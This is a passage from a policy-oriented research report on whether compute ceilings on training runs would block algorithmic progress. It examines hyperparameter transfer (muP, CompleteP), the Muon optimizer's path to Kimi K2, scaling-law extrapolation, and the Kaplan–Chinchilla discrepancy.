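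| Computation | FLOP | Compared with the 10^21 ceiling | Lowest example ceiling that permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short proxy run | 1 × 10^18 | 0.1% | 10^21 |
| One longer proxy run | 4 × 10^18 | 0.4% | 10^21 |
| All 467 proxy runs together | 8 × 10^20 | 79% | 10^21 |
| Full GPT-3 6.7B run | 1.2 × 10^22 | 12 times | 10^24 |

The search would be legal even if inspectors added up the compute from all its runs, so disputes over what counts as one experiment hardly matter here. A single H100 at full speed could finish it in about nine days. These totals may be slightly too high, because 101 of the 467 runs diverged and might have stopped early.

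The tuned model performed about as well as OpenAI's original GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, which takes roughly twice the compute to train on the same text. Taken at face value, this result implies a compute-equivalent gain of about two (the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improved method). At the threefold yearly progress that Epoch AI estimated for pre-training, a gain of that size takes around seven and a half months.

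The true gain from tuning was probably smaller. When the researchers retrained the original model for comparison, they mistakenly gave it a different method of tracking word positions than the tuned model used. They also trained the tuned model with 32-bit numbers because it kept diverging with 16-bit ones, and they lacked the compute to retrain the original at 32 bits. The tuned model beat the retrained one on most tests but did worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, when both saw several worked examples first.

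The divergences also show a limit of proxy models. The search on the small model had favoured aggressive settings, and the researchers traced the failures to numbers too small for the 16-bit format to represent. They discovered the problem only when they trained the full model, a run that a ceiling of 10^21 or 10^22 would have ruled out.

Settings can also be copied from a large model to a small one. In another project, a language model with 6 billion parameters kept becoming unstable midway through training. The researchers copied its settings, adjusted for size, to a model with 100 million parameters and reproduced the failure there. They then solved the problem by tuning the small model. A laboratory with records of past large runs could diagnose some of those runs' failures this way without exceeding a compute ceiling.

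### Depth, training length and batch size

The theory behind muP covers width. Yang and colleagues found that settings also carried over reasonably well to deeper models, longer training and larger batches (the amount of data a model processes before each update), as long as the small model met certain minimums, such as a width of 256 and 5,000 training steps. The best size for the starting weights did not carry over well between models of different depth. Settings that mainly prevent a model from memorising its data also carried over poorly. These include dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Work from 2025 and 2026 has closed several of these gaps.

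Each block of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, so a deep model has many additions. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each block's output by 1/L^α, where L is the depth and α lies between 0.5 and 1. In a model of 100 layers, α = 1 cuts each contribution to a hundredth, and α = 0.5 cuts it to a tenth. Only α = 1 kept the best learning rate stable from 2 to 128 layers, which is deeper than Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. This version, called CompleteP, used 11.8% fewer FLOP than muP for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (not counting word embeddings) and the best ratio of width to depth, and 34.4% fewer for a model of similar size with 179 layers.

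In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2025) corrected some details of CompleteP and found that every value of α they tested between 0.5 and 1 worked. The disagreement matters little in practice, since α = 1 worked for both teams. Their larger contribution is a set of rules for training length and batch size. If a developer makes the batch four times as large, the learning rate and weight decay should double. If training lasts four times as long with the same batch size, the best learning rate halves. If the developer lengthens training by enlarging the batch, with the same number of steps, the learning rate can stay the same. These rules let a developer tune on short runs as well as small models.

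The researchers used the rules to tune many more settings than a developer could explore at full size, with separate values for 13 types of component. The proxy had 50 million parameters and trained on 1.6 billion tokens, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per run. A ceiling of 10^21 FLOP would permit 2,000 such runs even if inspectors counted them all as one experiment. The team then copied the settings to a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 26 billion tokens, which took about 420 times the compute. On the proxy, training with one best value for all components took 2.3 times as long to reach the same loss as training with separate values. On the larger model it took only 1.32 times as long. The researchers couldn't tell whether the benefit shrank because the transfer was imperfect or because large models gain less from such detailed tuning.

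Weight decay matters more than the early work suggested. In AdamW, the common variant of Adam, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay setting. When muP lowers η sixteenfold in the hidden layers of a wide model, the decay also weakens sixteenfold. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) tested models of up to a billion parameters and reports that learning rates carry over well in longer runs only if the decay is independent of the learning rate, so that each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λ. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites several other studies with similar findings and notes that, without an adjustment to weight decay, muP works mainly early in training. Dey and colleagues and the Apple team both raise the hidden layers' weight decay in proportion to width, which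 cancels the weakening.

Learning-rate schedules remain a problem. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and the Apple team tested 4,842 ways of doing so for five lengths of training. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. The team tested its own transfer rules with only one shape of schedule and one dataset. Theory for other designs is advancing, and *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) derives a rule for how the learning rate should change with depth in image networks as well as Transformers.

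### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models, including DeepSeek-V3, use a mixture-of-experts design. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so most of the model's parameters are not used for any one token. The original muP had no rules for scaling the dimensions this design adds, such as the number of experts and the size of each.

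*μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) extended the rules to routers and experts and found that the best learning rate carried over between widths, though it rose slightly in wider models. A simpler scheme, which treats each expert like an ordinary layer and leaves the router alone, also worked, although no theory guarantees it. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, covered width, depth, the number of experts and their size together. Their settings transferred reliably between models with 51 million and 2 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens. They also report good performance when they tuned small models on short runs and used those settings to train larger models for longer. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposed another set of rules within months. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters,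 more than 300 times as many as the largest model in the Jiang team's transfer test, so the published evidence is thinnest for the large mixture-of-experts models where developers would most want to use these methods.

### Who uses these methods, and how far the evidence reaches

The clearest published case of a developer applying muP to a sizeable language model comes from Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's *µTransfer* describes the method as a way to tune networks that are "too expensive to train more than once", and says that OpenAI's researchers helped verify it. Researchers at Cerebras, a chip company, helped develop CompleteP and planned to train large, state-of-the-art models with it. Apple's researchers have used their version on research models. Companies rarely describe how they tune their largest models, so these reports probably understate how common the practice is. Microsoft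 has released software for muP, and the code for CompleteP is public, so a ceiling would come too late to stop anyone from getting the basic method.

The work also needs little compute. The largest model that Dey and colleagues trained for CompleteP used roughly 3 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP, and the Apple team's used about 2 × 10^20. Even these final tests would be legal under the lowest of the three ceilings, so researchers could still have found and published CompleteP's 12% saving, which equals about six weeks of progress at the threefold rate.

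Settings tuned under the ceiling are less certain to transfer to frontier scale. In the GPT-3 test, the full run used between 3,000 and 12,500 times as much compute as a single proxy run. A developer who tuned at 10^22 FLOP for a run of 10^26 would need the settings to hold across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which is within the range of that test. The increase would be 100,000-fold from 10^21, well beyond that range, and only 100-fold from 10^24. These ratios are an imperfect guide, because a run of 10^26 FLOP could fail for reasons that don't arise at 10^22, just as the 16-bit failures did not show up in the proxy. But a proxy at the 10^22 or 10^24 ceiling could be far larger than the 40-million-parameter model in the GPT-3 test, and larger proxies usually give more reliable settings.

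Developers also can't predict how well the full model will perform from good settings alone, so they extrapolate the loss from a series of runs of increasing size.

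## Can a series of small runs predict the result of a large one?

Developers could directly measure how much a new method improves a large model by training the model twice, once with the old method and once with the new one, but that doubles the cost, and a ceiling would forbid both runs. Instead, they train a series of smaller models of increasing size with each method and extend the trends to the size they plan to build.

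### From a ladder to a compute-equivalent gain

A laboratory might choose five sizes, each needing ten times as much compute as the one before. It trains every size with the old method and again with the new one, on the same data, and adjusts the settings for each size with rules such as muP. It then fits a scaling law to the final losses of each method:

loss = floor + a × C^−b

Here C is the training compute. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The number a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues collected exponents from earlier studies in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) and found that nearly all are close to 0.05 when the floor is zero. At 0.05, ten times the compute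 lowers the loss by only 11%.

The laboratory extends both curves to the planned size and reads off the loss the new method should reach. It then works out how much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss. The ratio of that amount to the new method's compute is the compute-equivalent gain. If the curves share a floor and an exponent, the gain is (a of the old method ÷ a of the new one)^(1/b). When b is 0.05, the power is 20, so small differences in loss correspond to large amounts of compute. A new method that lowers the loss by 1% is equivalent to using 1.2 times the compute, and one that lowers it by 3.4% is equivalent to using twice the compute.

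Suppose the largest models on the ladder use 10^22 FLOP, the loss floor is zero, and the loss at that size is 2.500 with the old method and 2.415 with the new one. The gain is two, meaning the old method needs twice as much compute to reach the same loss. The laboratory plans a run of 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 times larger, and expects a loss of 1.577 with the old method and 1.524 with the new one. The table shows how the result changes if the new method's exponent differs slightly from the fitted value.

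| Actual exponent of the new method | Its loss at 10^26 FLOP | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 1.596 | 0.8 |
| 0.050 (the fitted value) | 1.524 | 2.0 |
| 0.055 | 1.455 | 5.0 |

An error of 0.005 in the exponent misstates the gain by a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. In the first row, a method that seemed to halve the compute needed for training is actually worse than the one it replaced. The factor is the extrapolation distance raised to the ratio of the error to the exponent, here 10,000^0.1.

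A lower ceiling lengthens the extrapolation, but the uncertainty grows slowly. For the same error in the exponent, the predicted gain at 10^26 FLOP is off by a factor of 3.2 if the largest run uses 10^21 FLOP and by a factor of 1.6 if it uses 10^24, so raising the ceiling a thousandfold only halves the factor.

How inspectors count experiments matters even less for the series of runs itself. The smaller models add little compute. If each size uses a tenth of the compute of the next, the two series together use about 2.2 times as much as the largest run. A laboratory that had to fit the whole comparison under 10^22 FLOP could still train the largest model in each series with 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and the factor would rise from 2.5 to 2.7.

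### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gives the clearest public demonstration. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, then its largest model, on a collection of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted the formula above to models trained the same way with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using partial results, and the final loss fell very close to the curve. OpenAI had built its training system to behave predictably at different sizes.

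In a second forecast, this time of a skill, OpenAI used models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval. The researchers assumed that the average negative logarithm of the success rate would shrink as a power of compute. They set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered their predictions before training ended. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

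This method works only for problems that the small models solve at least sometimes, since otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. Trends can also change direction. On a reasoning test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which gives the following upper limits for the runs used to make each forecast.

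| Forecast | Largest run used | Under a 10^21 ceiling | Under a 10^22 ceiling | Under a 10^24 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 2 × 10^21 | Twice the limit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Programming problems | 2 × 10^22 | 20 times the limit | Twice the limit | Allowed |

The lowest ceiling would probably still have allowed a good forecast of the loss. Ferbach and colleagues read the points off OpenAI's graph and found that the runs covered about ten orders of magnitude of compute. A curve with a floor fitted the points almost perfectly, and noticeably better than one without. Removing any runs between 10^21 and 2 × 10^21 FLOP would have left most of the range of compute.

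OpenAI reported its own success and withheld the model's size, data and design, so outsiders can't repeat the test or learn how many other forecasts failed. The forecast also covered one recipe that OpenAI had already chosen, whereas a laboratory deciding whether to adopt a new method needs to predict the difference between two recipes.

### Ladders published by open developers

Forecasts fixed in advance, like OpenAI's, are harder to find among developers who publish their methods. In 2025 and 2026 they mostly published ladders, with a claim about what the trend implies at larger sizes. The paper by Ferbach and colleagues, who mostly work at universities in Montreal, is among the most detailed. They tested ADANA, a new optimizer, which is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. ADANA averages error signals over a longer period as training continues, whereas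 the standard optimizer, AdamW, averages them over a fixed number of steps.

Their ladder ran from 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Training the largest model took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, so every run would be legal under the lowest ceiling. They searched for the best learning rate on models of up to 664 million parameters and used a fitted rule for the larger ones. To calculate gains, they joined neighbouring points on the AdamW ladder with straight lines and read off the compute at which AdamW reached the same loss. At the top of the ladder, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as ADANA.

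The whole project took about 22 years of H100 time, or nearly 7 × 10^23 FLOP if the GPUs ran at full speed. That is more than 800 times the compute of the largest run, because the team trained many models to tune and compare optimizers. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would have stopped the project only if it applied to all the runs combined.

The results also show why developers use several sizes, since a test at one size can't reveal trends. Several optimizers beat AdamW on the small models, but their lead shrank as the models grew. One version of ADANA, which gave more weight to old error signals, also lost ground with size, while a more cautious version gained ground. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a combined gain of about 3.5 from three established techniques on a model with 165 million parameters. That measurement alone can't show whether the gain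 would be the same at a billion parameters or a trillion.

Josephson argues that the largest advances need a lot of compute to discover and confirm. The researcher Tom Davidson replies that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. They partly disagree about what counts as small. Josephson points out that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, and 100 H100s running for a week could perform 6 × 10^22 operations. The two lower ceilings would make such experiments illegal.

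A harder problem for forecasts is that different curves can fit the same series of runs. Ferbach and colleagues fitted several to their AdamW results, and the exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on the floor they assumed. Their best fit was the sum of two power laws, one that falls quickly at small sizes and one that falls slowly at large sizes. The table extends three of their curves to frontier scale, using their published constants.

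| Curve fitted to the AdamW ladder | Loss at 8 × 10^20 FLOP (largest run) | Loss at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One power law, floor close to zero | 2.48 | 1.42 |
| One power law, floor of 1.05 | 2.49 | 1.65 |
| Two power laws, floor of 0.11 | 2.51 | 1.72 |

The two curves nearly agree for the largest model the team trained but diverge beyond it. The first predicts that a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the loss that the second predicts for 10^26 FLOP, which is 25 times as much compute. A ceiling would make it hard to tell which curve is right, because it would ban the runs that could settle the question.

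Comparing two methods is easier, since both presumably have the same floor and an error in it affects both curves similarly. The five optimizers also had nearly equal exponents, between 0.073 and 0.077 when fitted with a single power law. If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay constant with size. But the extrapolation is long, so a true difference of 0.004 would change the gain at 10^26 FLOP by a factor of almost two. Ferbach and colleagues call the differences modest and say that checking them will take further scaling experiments.

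Some algorithmic improvements save more compute at larger scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind Epoch AI's estimate of threefold yearly progress, calculated the gain from a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. For each compute budget, it found the lowest loss that the older formula allowed and then the compute the newer formula needed to match it. The older formula needed 1.75 times as much compute as the newer one for models the size of GPT-2, and four times as much for Google's much larger PaLM. A laboratory that measured the gain only at the smaller size and assumed it was constant would have missed more than half of the gain at the larger size.

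### Muon, from a contest to a trillion parameters

The optimizer Muon shows that an idea tested with little compute can work in much larger runs. Keller Jordan and other researchers developed it in 2024 for speed-run contests, where the goal is to train a small model to a fixed score as fast as possible. In the best-known contest, competitors train a model with 124 million parameters on eight H100s. By October 2024, Muon had helped bring the record below half an hour, so the record run used at most 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

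Most of a language model's weights form large matrices, and an ordinary update often changes a matrix strongly in a few directions and barely in the rest. Muon evens out the strength of the update across directions, so the model also learns from the weaker ones. It does this with five rounds of matrix multiplication at each training step. AdamW still updates the word embeddings and the weights that don't form suitable matrices.

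*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that Muon's advantage shrank when Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, moved to larger models and more data. Weights and layer outputs kept growing until the 16-bit number format could no longer represent them precisely. The company found the solution, weight decay, by training a model of 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount for that size. Without weight decay, Muon learned faster than AdamW at first, but some of the model's weights then grew too large. With it, Muon beat both AdamW and the original Muon. One such run takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, half the lowest ceiling.

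The second change rescaled Muon's updates. Muon's typical update to a grid is one divided by the square root of the grid's longer side, or 1/32 for a side of 1,024 and 1/128 for a side of 16,384. The largest grids therefore learned too slowly and very small ones too fast. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by the square root of the longer side and then by 0.2 to match the usual size of AdamW's updates, which also let them reuse learning rates tuned for AdamW.

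They also had to rewrite the software. AdamW can update each weight separately, so many chips can share the work easily. Muon needs the whole grid of weights at once, so the chips must first collect the pieces.

With the changes in place, Moonshot trained a ladder with each optimizer, using roughly 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP per run. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. The company then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight scored higher on a broad knowledge test than other public models trained with similar compute. That comparison is weaker evidence for Muon than the ladder, because the models also differed in data and design.

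Kimi K2, released in July 2025, took about 30 times as much compute to train. It has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Attention scores had grown out of control in a mid-sized run with Muon, so Moonshot also had to add a step that shrinks the relevant weights whenever the scores become too large.

| Step | Approximate compute of the largest run | Lowest example ceiling that permits it | Change made |
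|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-run contest, 2024 | 10^19 FLOP | 10^21 | The original method |
| Test with 800 million parameters | 5 × 10^20 | 10^21 | Weight decay |
| Moonshot's ladder | 10^21 | 10^21, or slightly above it | Updates scaled to the size of each grid |
| Moonlight, 2025 | 10^23 | 10^24 | Software for sharing the work among chips |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | 3 × 10^24 | None | A limit on attention scores |

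Under the lowest ceiling, Moonshot could have done nearly everything up to Moonlight, including finding and solving the problem with weight growth. It could not have confirmed the result on a large model, and it might not have learned about the attention scores until after the ceiling ended.

According to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 also uses Muon with Moonshot's rescaling, but with a factor of 0.18 instead of 0.2. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models, in runs of about 5 × 10^22 FLOP each. Muon matched or beat AdamW, and it kept improving with larger batches while AdamW did not. One model contained an unusual type of layer, and the researchers got better results by training some of its weights with AdamW instead.

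Estimates of the gain vary. Ferbach and colleagues found that Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as size increased in their ladder. They also cite a 2025 study in which the gain stayed between 1.3 and 1.4 across sizes, well below Moonshot's 1.9. Part of the gap may be due to how carefully each team tuned AdamW.

Muon's extra work at each step also affects how much compute it saves, and a small run measures that work poorly. *Dion* (2025) estimated it by calculation for a run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In theory, Muon adds 0.5% to the compute, but the existing software made groups of chips repeat the same calculations, so the real figure would have been higher. A ceiling would still allow this kind of estimate but would prevent anyone from checking it at full size.

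Researchers still extrapolate improvements to Muon in the same way. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) tested a different method of applying weight decay on small mixture-of-experts models, with settings that imitate frontier training. The change generally saved more time on bigger models and longer runs. The paper suggests that it could speed up frontier training substantially if the trend continues, but acknowledges that its largest run was orders of magnitude smaller than frontier runs.

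### Reproducing the failures of large models in small ones

A scaling law predicts the loss of a run that goes well, but large runs can also fail, as the GPT-3 test of muP did at first. Researchers have looked for ways to provoke such failures in small models. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) did this for two problems known from large models. In one, attention scores grow until the model attends almost entirely to a single token. In the other, the raw scores from which the model calculates its word probabilities drift far from their normal range.

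They found that small models develop both problems if the learning rate is high enough. The remedies developers had used on large models also worked on the small ones. The first rescales the vectors that attention compares, and the second adds a small penalty when the output scores drift. Training a model with 10 million parameters on 10 billion tokens uses 6 × 10^17 FLOP, so even the lowest ceiling would permit more than 1,000 such runs in a single experiment.

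These proxies work best for problems that someone has already seen. Wortsman's team knew what to look for because earlier developers had trained large models and reported what went wrong. Under a ceiling, researchers would have fewer chances to discover new problems. New methods can also bring back old problems. Kimi K2 needed a limit on attention scores two years after this work described how to study such problems in small runs.

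Some failures do appear below the ceilings if the series of runs extends to large enough sizes. Ferbach and colleagues tested a version of ADANA that kept one of AdamW's fixed settings. It performed as well as the full version on small models, but one run diverged at about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, near the largest size in the series. A laboratory that stopped at 10^19 FLOP would have missed the problem, but the 10^21 ceiling allows runs large enough to find it.

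The same team also used a simplified mathematical problem as a proxy that needs even less compute. In one version, each example updates only one of 1,000 separate groups of weights, much as rare words and rarely used experts receive few updates in a real model. Three optimizers, including the basic ADANA, diverged on this problem, and the team designed a variant that stayed stable. The variant did slightly worse than the basic version on the team's language models, which had no experts. The team therefore used the proxy to identify a risk for mixture-of-experts models that it could not test on the main ladder.

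Developers can also use small models to choose training data, by training one on each candidate collection of text and comparing their scores. The creators of FineWeb, the public web-text collection that Ferbach's team used, tested their filters with models of about 1.8 billion parameters trained on 28 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per run. They only needed to rank the collections, which is easier than predicting an exact loss at frontier scale. The ranking may still change if larger models benefit from different text.

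## Which ideas cannot be judged on small models?

The strongest argument for a ceiling is that some ideas may help only large models and do nothing for small ones, or even harm them. Both muP and Muon helped small models from the start, so researchers could find them with little compute. If the most important advances help only large models, researchers limited to small experiments would discard them or never notice them, and a ceiling would slow progress far more than we would expect from muP and Muon.

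An idea is scale-invariant if its compute-equivalent gain is the same at every size, and scale-dependent if the gain appears or grows only in large models. A scale-invariant method that halves the compute needed at 10^18 FLOP still halves it at 10^26. In a scaling law, such a method leaves the exponent unchanged, while a method that raises the exponent gains more with every increase in compute.

### Where past gains came from

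The main evidence that scale-dependent ideas have dominated algorithmic progress comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Epoch AI's estimate of threefold yearly progress compounds to a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that factor to particular inventions.

Researchers started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and compared the compute each variant needed to reach the same loss.

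| Modern component | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the input of each block | Rescaling its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Basic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Fixed wave patterns | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each block | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Current learning-rate schedule | Two older schedules | Under 1.05 |

A model with the older version of every part except the optimizer needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern model. The researchers had predicted 3.55 times from testing each part separately. They suggest that tests of single parts exaggerate the value of each because an old part works badly in a modern design.

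They then trained three designs at about a dozen sizes each, tuning the learning rate for each design. The designs were the modern Transformer, the "retro" Transformer with the older components, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads a text one token at a time. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. With a loss floor of 1.9, the exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the newer components are roughly scale-invariant. The LSTM improves more slowly, and each tenfold increase in the modern Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

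The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. A team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published a formula for this in 2020, and DeepMind replaced it in 2022 with one named after its Chinchilla model. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that DeepMind's formula was correct and calculated, without training any models, how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's.

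Finally, they extended all the trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. MIT FutureTech, the team's laboratory, summarised an earlier version of the paper that extended the trends to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and gave 91%. The total falls short of Epoch AI's 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better training data or many small, untested improvements might explain the gap.

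The scale-dependent share may be higher still, because the row of scale-invariant changes includes a fixed factor of two for mixture-of-experts designs, taken from earlier literature. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research institute Forethought in August 2026, cites two studies that estimate sevenfold gains at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold gains at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

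Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would hinder the discovery of such advances as well as their use. In the earlier version of their paper, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as budgets grew, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP, and most of that smaller gain came from the Transformer. Efficiency doubled about every 13 months at constant compute, compared with every 7 months along the historical trend. Forethought, however, infers that a cap on training runs would hold for longer than the threefold yearly rate in MIRI's argument implies, which weakens the case for restricting research at all. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI also accepts that much of the measured progress may come from a handful of scale-dependent changes.

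The measured gain also depends on the starting point. Measured against LSTMs, mixture-of-experts Transformers appear to improve by about 63% a year as budgets grow, but they show a constant twofold gain over ordinary Transformers. An agreement signed now would start from Transformers, which every developer already has, so a ceiling can no longer prevent the change with the largest gain in the table. It could only delay the next idea of that kind, and the study found just one change that large in more than a decade.

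### How small a model already shows the Transformer's advantage

All of the team's own training runs would have been legal under the lowest ceiling, 10^21 FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, a five-thousandth of that limit. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, older Nvidia chips that together are about as fast as one H100. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed less than 3 × 10^20 FLOP in that time, so the final experiments combined would have fitted within a single permitted experiment.

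This is a problem for the argument that a ceiling would hide such advances. The 88% figure is reliable only if the trends measured on small models are, and in that case small models were enough to reveal the most valuable change of the period.

The Transformer already outperforms the LSTM at tiny scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss that takes the Transformer about 10^15 FLOP, or one second on an H100. At a lower loss, which the Transformer reaches after about half a minute, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. The next table applies the published fits at larger sizes. Its second column compares the retro Transformer with the LSTM, and the figures in that column could be off by several per cent because the published constants are rounded.

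| Compute | Transformer over LSTM | Chinchilla's proportions over Kaplan's |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 60 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 280 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 600 | 1.9 |
| 10^22 | 1,300 | 3.4 |

The team's extrapolation uses a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, barely above the middle example ceiling of 10^22, because it follows the trend for notable models of all kinds rather than that year's largest runs. A developer who obeyed that ceiling could have discovered the 3,360-fold gain and used nearly all of it.

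Small runs show the direction of a trend more reliably than its size. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A developer choosing between the two designs would make the same choice anywhere in that range. They also warn that nobody has tuned LSTMs at many sizes as carefully as Transformers, so the true gap may be narrower.

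The first Transformers also did better than their rivals at a small scale, although the test is easier with hindsight than it was in 2017. The smaller of the two original models used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and translated English into German slightly better than a rival set of models that had used 7.7 × 10^19. In speech recognition, however, a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small sizes, while Transformers improved faster as they grew. A laboratory would have needed to test several sizes to see the Transformer catching up, and would have rejected it after testing only one small size.

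### The Kaplan error

The change in the ratio of model size to training text is a harder case, because its benefit almost vanishes below 10^20 FLOP. Small experiments also produced the mistaken formula that this change corrected. Kaplan's team found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind found a power of 0.5, so the model and the text should each be 3.2 times larger. GPT-3 and several later models followed Kaplan's formula and were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

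In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the error with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then changed the method step by step. The table gives the power they measured at each stage on one of their two datasets. Their starting point corresponds to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team measured before adjusting for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73.

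| Method | Power of compute |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate during each run | 0.57 |
| Constant learning rate, with settings tuned for each size | 0.50 |

The last layer turns a model's internal numbers into word probabilities. Leaving it out of the compute count understates the total by about 10% for the largest models in the study and about 90% for the smallest. During warm-up, the opening phase of training, the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's team fixed this phase at about 1.6 billion tokens, which is longer than the best total training length for many small models. DeepMind had blamed how Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate, but correcting that had little effect.

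Finding the right answer took little compute. The search for settings used 2 × 10^20 FLOP and training the series of models used about 1.5 × 10^20, together about a third of the lowest ceiling. Porian and colleagues estimate that searching on smaller models would have worked almost as well with 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The fit used runs of up to about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and its prediction of the best model size at Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. That budget is about 23,000 times the largest run in the fit, a bigger extrapolation than going from the middle ceiling to a run of 10^26 FLOP.

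Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, needed even less compute. They started from DeepMind's published loss formula and simulated what Kaplan's team would have measured on small models when leaving word embeddings out of the parameter count, as it did. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters but a negligible share of a large one's. The simulation gave a power of 0.74 to 0.78. They then confirmed the explanation by training five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The largest run used about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP, or 15 seconds on an H100.

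Both studies came two years after DeepMind published the right answer, and Pearce and Song relied on DeepMind's numbers. Nobody published the correction between 2020 and 2022, although it would have cost very little. DeepMind's experiments, which were much larger than those of Porian's team, exposed an error that researchers could in principle have found with small ones.

Flaws in method also affect large runs less. As models grow, the last layer takes up a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of training, and performance depends less on exact settings. Porian and colleagues point out that scale may fix all three problems without anyone noticing them. Under a ceiling, researchers would need better methods to reach the same conclusions, and a mistake like Kaplan's might last longer.

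### Methods that make small models worse

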